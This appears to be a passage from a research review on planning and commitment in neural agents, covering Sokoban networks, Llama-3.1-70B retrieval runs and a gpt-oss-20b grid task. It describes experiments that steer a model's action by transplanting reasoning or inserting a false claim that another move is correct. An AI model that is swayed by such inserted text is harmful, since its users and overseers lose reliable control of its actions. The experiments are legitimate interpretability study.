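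Bush and colleagues' network sometimes kept an old route when a better one appeared. In five example levels, they removed a wall after the agent had started, which opened a shorter route for a box. The arrows switched to the new route in three levels and stayed on the old one in two. When they added a wall across the planned route, the arrows changed to a route around it in all five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

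Taufeeque and colleagues found a mechanism in the other network that could explain this. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker, so an established route might prevent a new one from developing. However, ten chosen examples cannot show how often this happens, and walls do not move in ordinary Sokoban. The researchers also don't report starting the agent afresh on the altered boards, and it might have missed the shorter route then too.

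Resetting the network's whole memory once, after it has finished its plan, would help settle the question. The tester would let the agent play until the probes show a correct route for every remaining box, then reset the memory and leave the board unchanged. In half of the runs the agent would move at once, and in the other half it would first stand still for five steps. If it succeeded only when it had time to plan again, it must have been relying on the stored plan. If it did equally well without that time, it could rebuild the plan within one move, though it might not normally do so.

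Resetting the memory would not always change the route, even in a network that stores its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network breaks some ties between equally good routes with a fixed bias, such as preferring down to right, so it would probably choose the same route again after a reset. The tester could instead replace the memory once with the memory from a run that was following the other route on the same board. A network that stores its plan would then take the other route, while one that rebuilds its plan before every move would return to its usual route.

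### Similar hidden states in repeated runs

Some researchers look for signs that a language model agent has settled on a course before it finishes. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions by searching for and retrieving documents, with ten runs per question. At each step, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states of each pair of runs. They then measured how much the total number of steps varied between the runs, relative to the average.

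Runs of the same question tended to vary less in length when their hidden states at step 4 were more alike. The correlation across 94 questions was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences between questions in that variation. Mehta and Datta chose this step and the network layer after examining 55 combinations, but the result remained statistically significant after a correction for that search. The correlation also appeared in two other models, and reached −0.83 for Llama on a second set of questions.

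The similarity of the runs' retrieved text, a simpler measure, predicted the variation better. It correlated with the variation at −0.63, which accounts for about 40% of the differences. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full retrieved text, they detected no further predictive value in the hidden states. Runs that read the same documents end up in similar states and then behave similarly, whether or not they have committed to a plan. The correlation also came almost entirely from easy questions (−0.57), and was practically zero for hard ones (−0.02).

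Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent settle on a reasoning strategy by adding an instruction after the third step to commit to one. They compared this with adding neutral text of the same length and with adding no text.

| Added text | Variation in number of steps | Hidden-state similarity at step 4 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.922 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.132 | 0.979 | 90.2% |
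| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 0.995 | 90.8% |

Runs with the instruction varied 28% less than runs with the filler, but slightly more than half of that difference arose because runs with the filler varied more than runs with no added text. Compared with no added text, the instruction reduced variation by 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction did not improve accuracy. The filler made the hidden states more alike but, if anything, made the runs more variable, so similar hidden states do not reliably mean similar behaviour.

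Mehta and Datta compared different runs at the same step, not one run with its own earlier plan, so even a strong correlation would have measured settling rather than plan-keeping. Suppose five runs plan to look up a film first, five plan to look up its director, and all ten follow their plans perfectly. Their hidden states at step 4 may still differ a lot. Ten runs that re-optimise at every step could have almost identical states if they find the same documents. The replay pairing in Mehta and Datta's other study at least compares versions of a single run.

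Settling is also a poor guide to whether the agent is right. Average similarity was 0.932 for questions that the agent usually got wrong with the same answer and 0.903 for questions it usually got right, and the difference was not significant. Mehta and Datta propose giving every run the same documents while letting its reasoning vary, which would separate the effect of the reading from that of the reasoning.

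### Moving reasoning from one decision to another

A model can also settle on an action while still reasoning about a single move. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid, writing out its reasoning before each move. The researchers stopped this reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forced the model to choose a direction and recorded the probability of each direction.

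Across 1,276 decisions, the action the model eventually took had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The researchers define commitment as the point after which the most probable action no longer changes. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the most probable action changed an average of six times before commitment. In 753 decisions the model also committed explicitly in the text, but its forced choice had almost always stabilised earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens (pieces of text).

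The commitment point can be identified only afterwards, so it does not mean that the model could no longer change its choice. Even when the eventual action had a probability above 0.9, the model had about a 9% chance of later switching at least once.

To test whether the written reasoning affects the choice, the researchers combined the grid from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. They did this with 396 pairs, cutting the borrowed reasoning about 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through. On average, the agent gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had originally ended in, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move originally chosen for the grid.

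The effect was already strong when the researchers used only the first tenth of the reasoning. This is odd because, in ordinary runs, the eventual action was still far from favoured at that stage. The transplanted decisions may have been unusually easy to predict, or the borrowed text may have described the grid so inaccurately that the model answered for the wrong grid.

Adding a single sentence claiming that the second most probable move was correct could have a similar effect. The model switched to that move every time when its eventual action had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

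These results show that the text written so far can determine the next action, but they do not show that an agent keeps a plan from one move to the next. At every move, this agent saw the current grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier positions, actions or reasoning, so it had no earlier plan to keep. Following borrowed reasoning also need not involve commitment, because a model that re-optimises will choose badly too if it accepts a false description of the grid. To test plan-keeping, the researchers could let the agent see its reasoning from earlier moves and replace only the stated plan, leaving the description of the grid correct.

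### What probes and edits can miss

A probe can find information that the network does not use. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, changing the path channels for the agent's movement produced the intended change of move in 53.2% of cases. Changing the memory according to an earlier probe for the same movement did so in only 20.7%. They conclude that the earlier probes also relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Both figures are lower than they might be because the agent's own path matters only when it is not pushing a box.

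The grid experiments include three cases where a language model had the right information but did not act on it. The model chose to move in a blocked direction, but when the researchers asked in a separate call whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered that it was. The model may have worked this out only in response to the separate question.

An unsuccessful edit is also hard to interpret. The researchers could use the hidden states near the end of the visible reasoning to predict well how strongly the model favoured one action over the others. But adding a pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random pattern. Replacing the whole stretch of hidden states with one from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. How strongly a model favours an action is different information from which action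 it favours, and the network may store the latter elsewhere or in several places at once.

Even a successful edit can push a network into states that it never reaches in normal use, and a change in behaviour after such an edit may show only how the network malfunctions. Bush and colleagues found that edits that were too weak hardly changed the agent's route, and that stronger edits raised the success rate only up to a point, after which it fell. They attribute the fall to activity outside the network's normal range.

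A memory reset carries the same risk, but the risk is easier to check in Sokoban because a half-finished level is itself a legal level. The tester can start new episodes from the same board and measure how often the network solves it. If the network usually fails in these episodes, a failure after the reset would not show that it had lost a plan.
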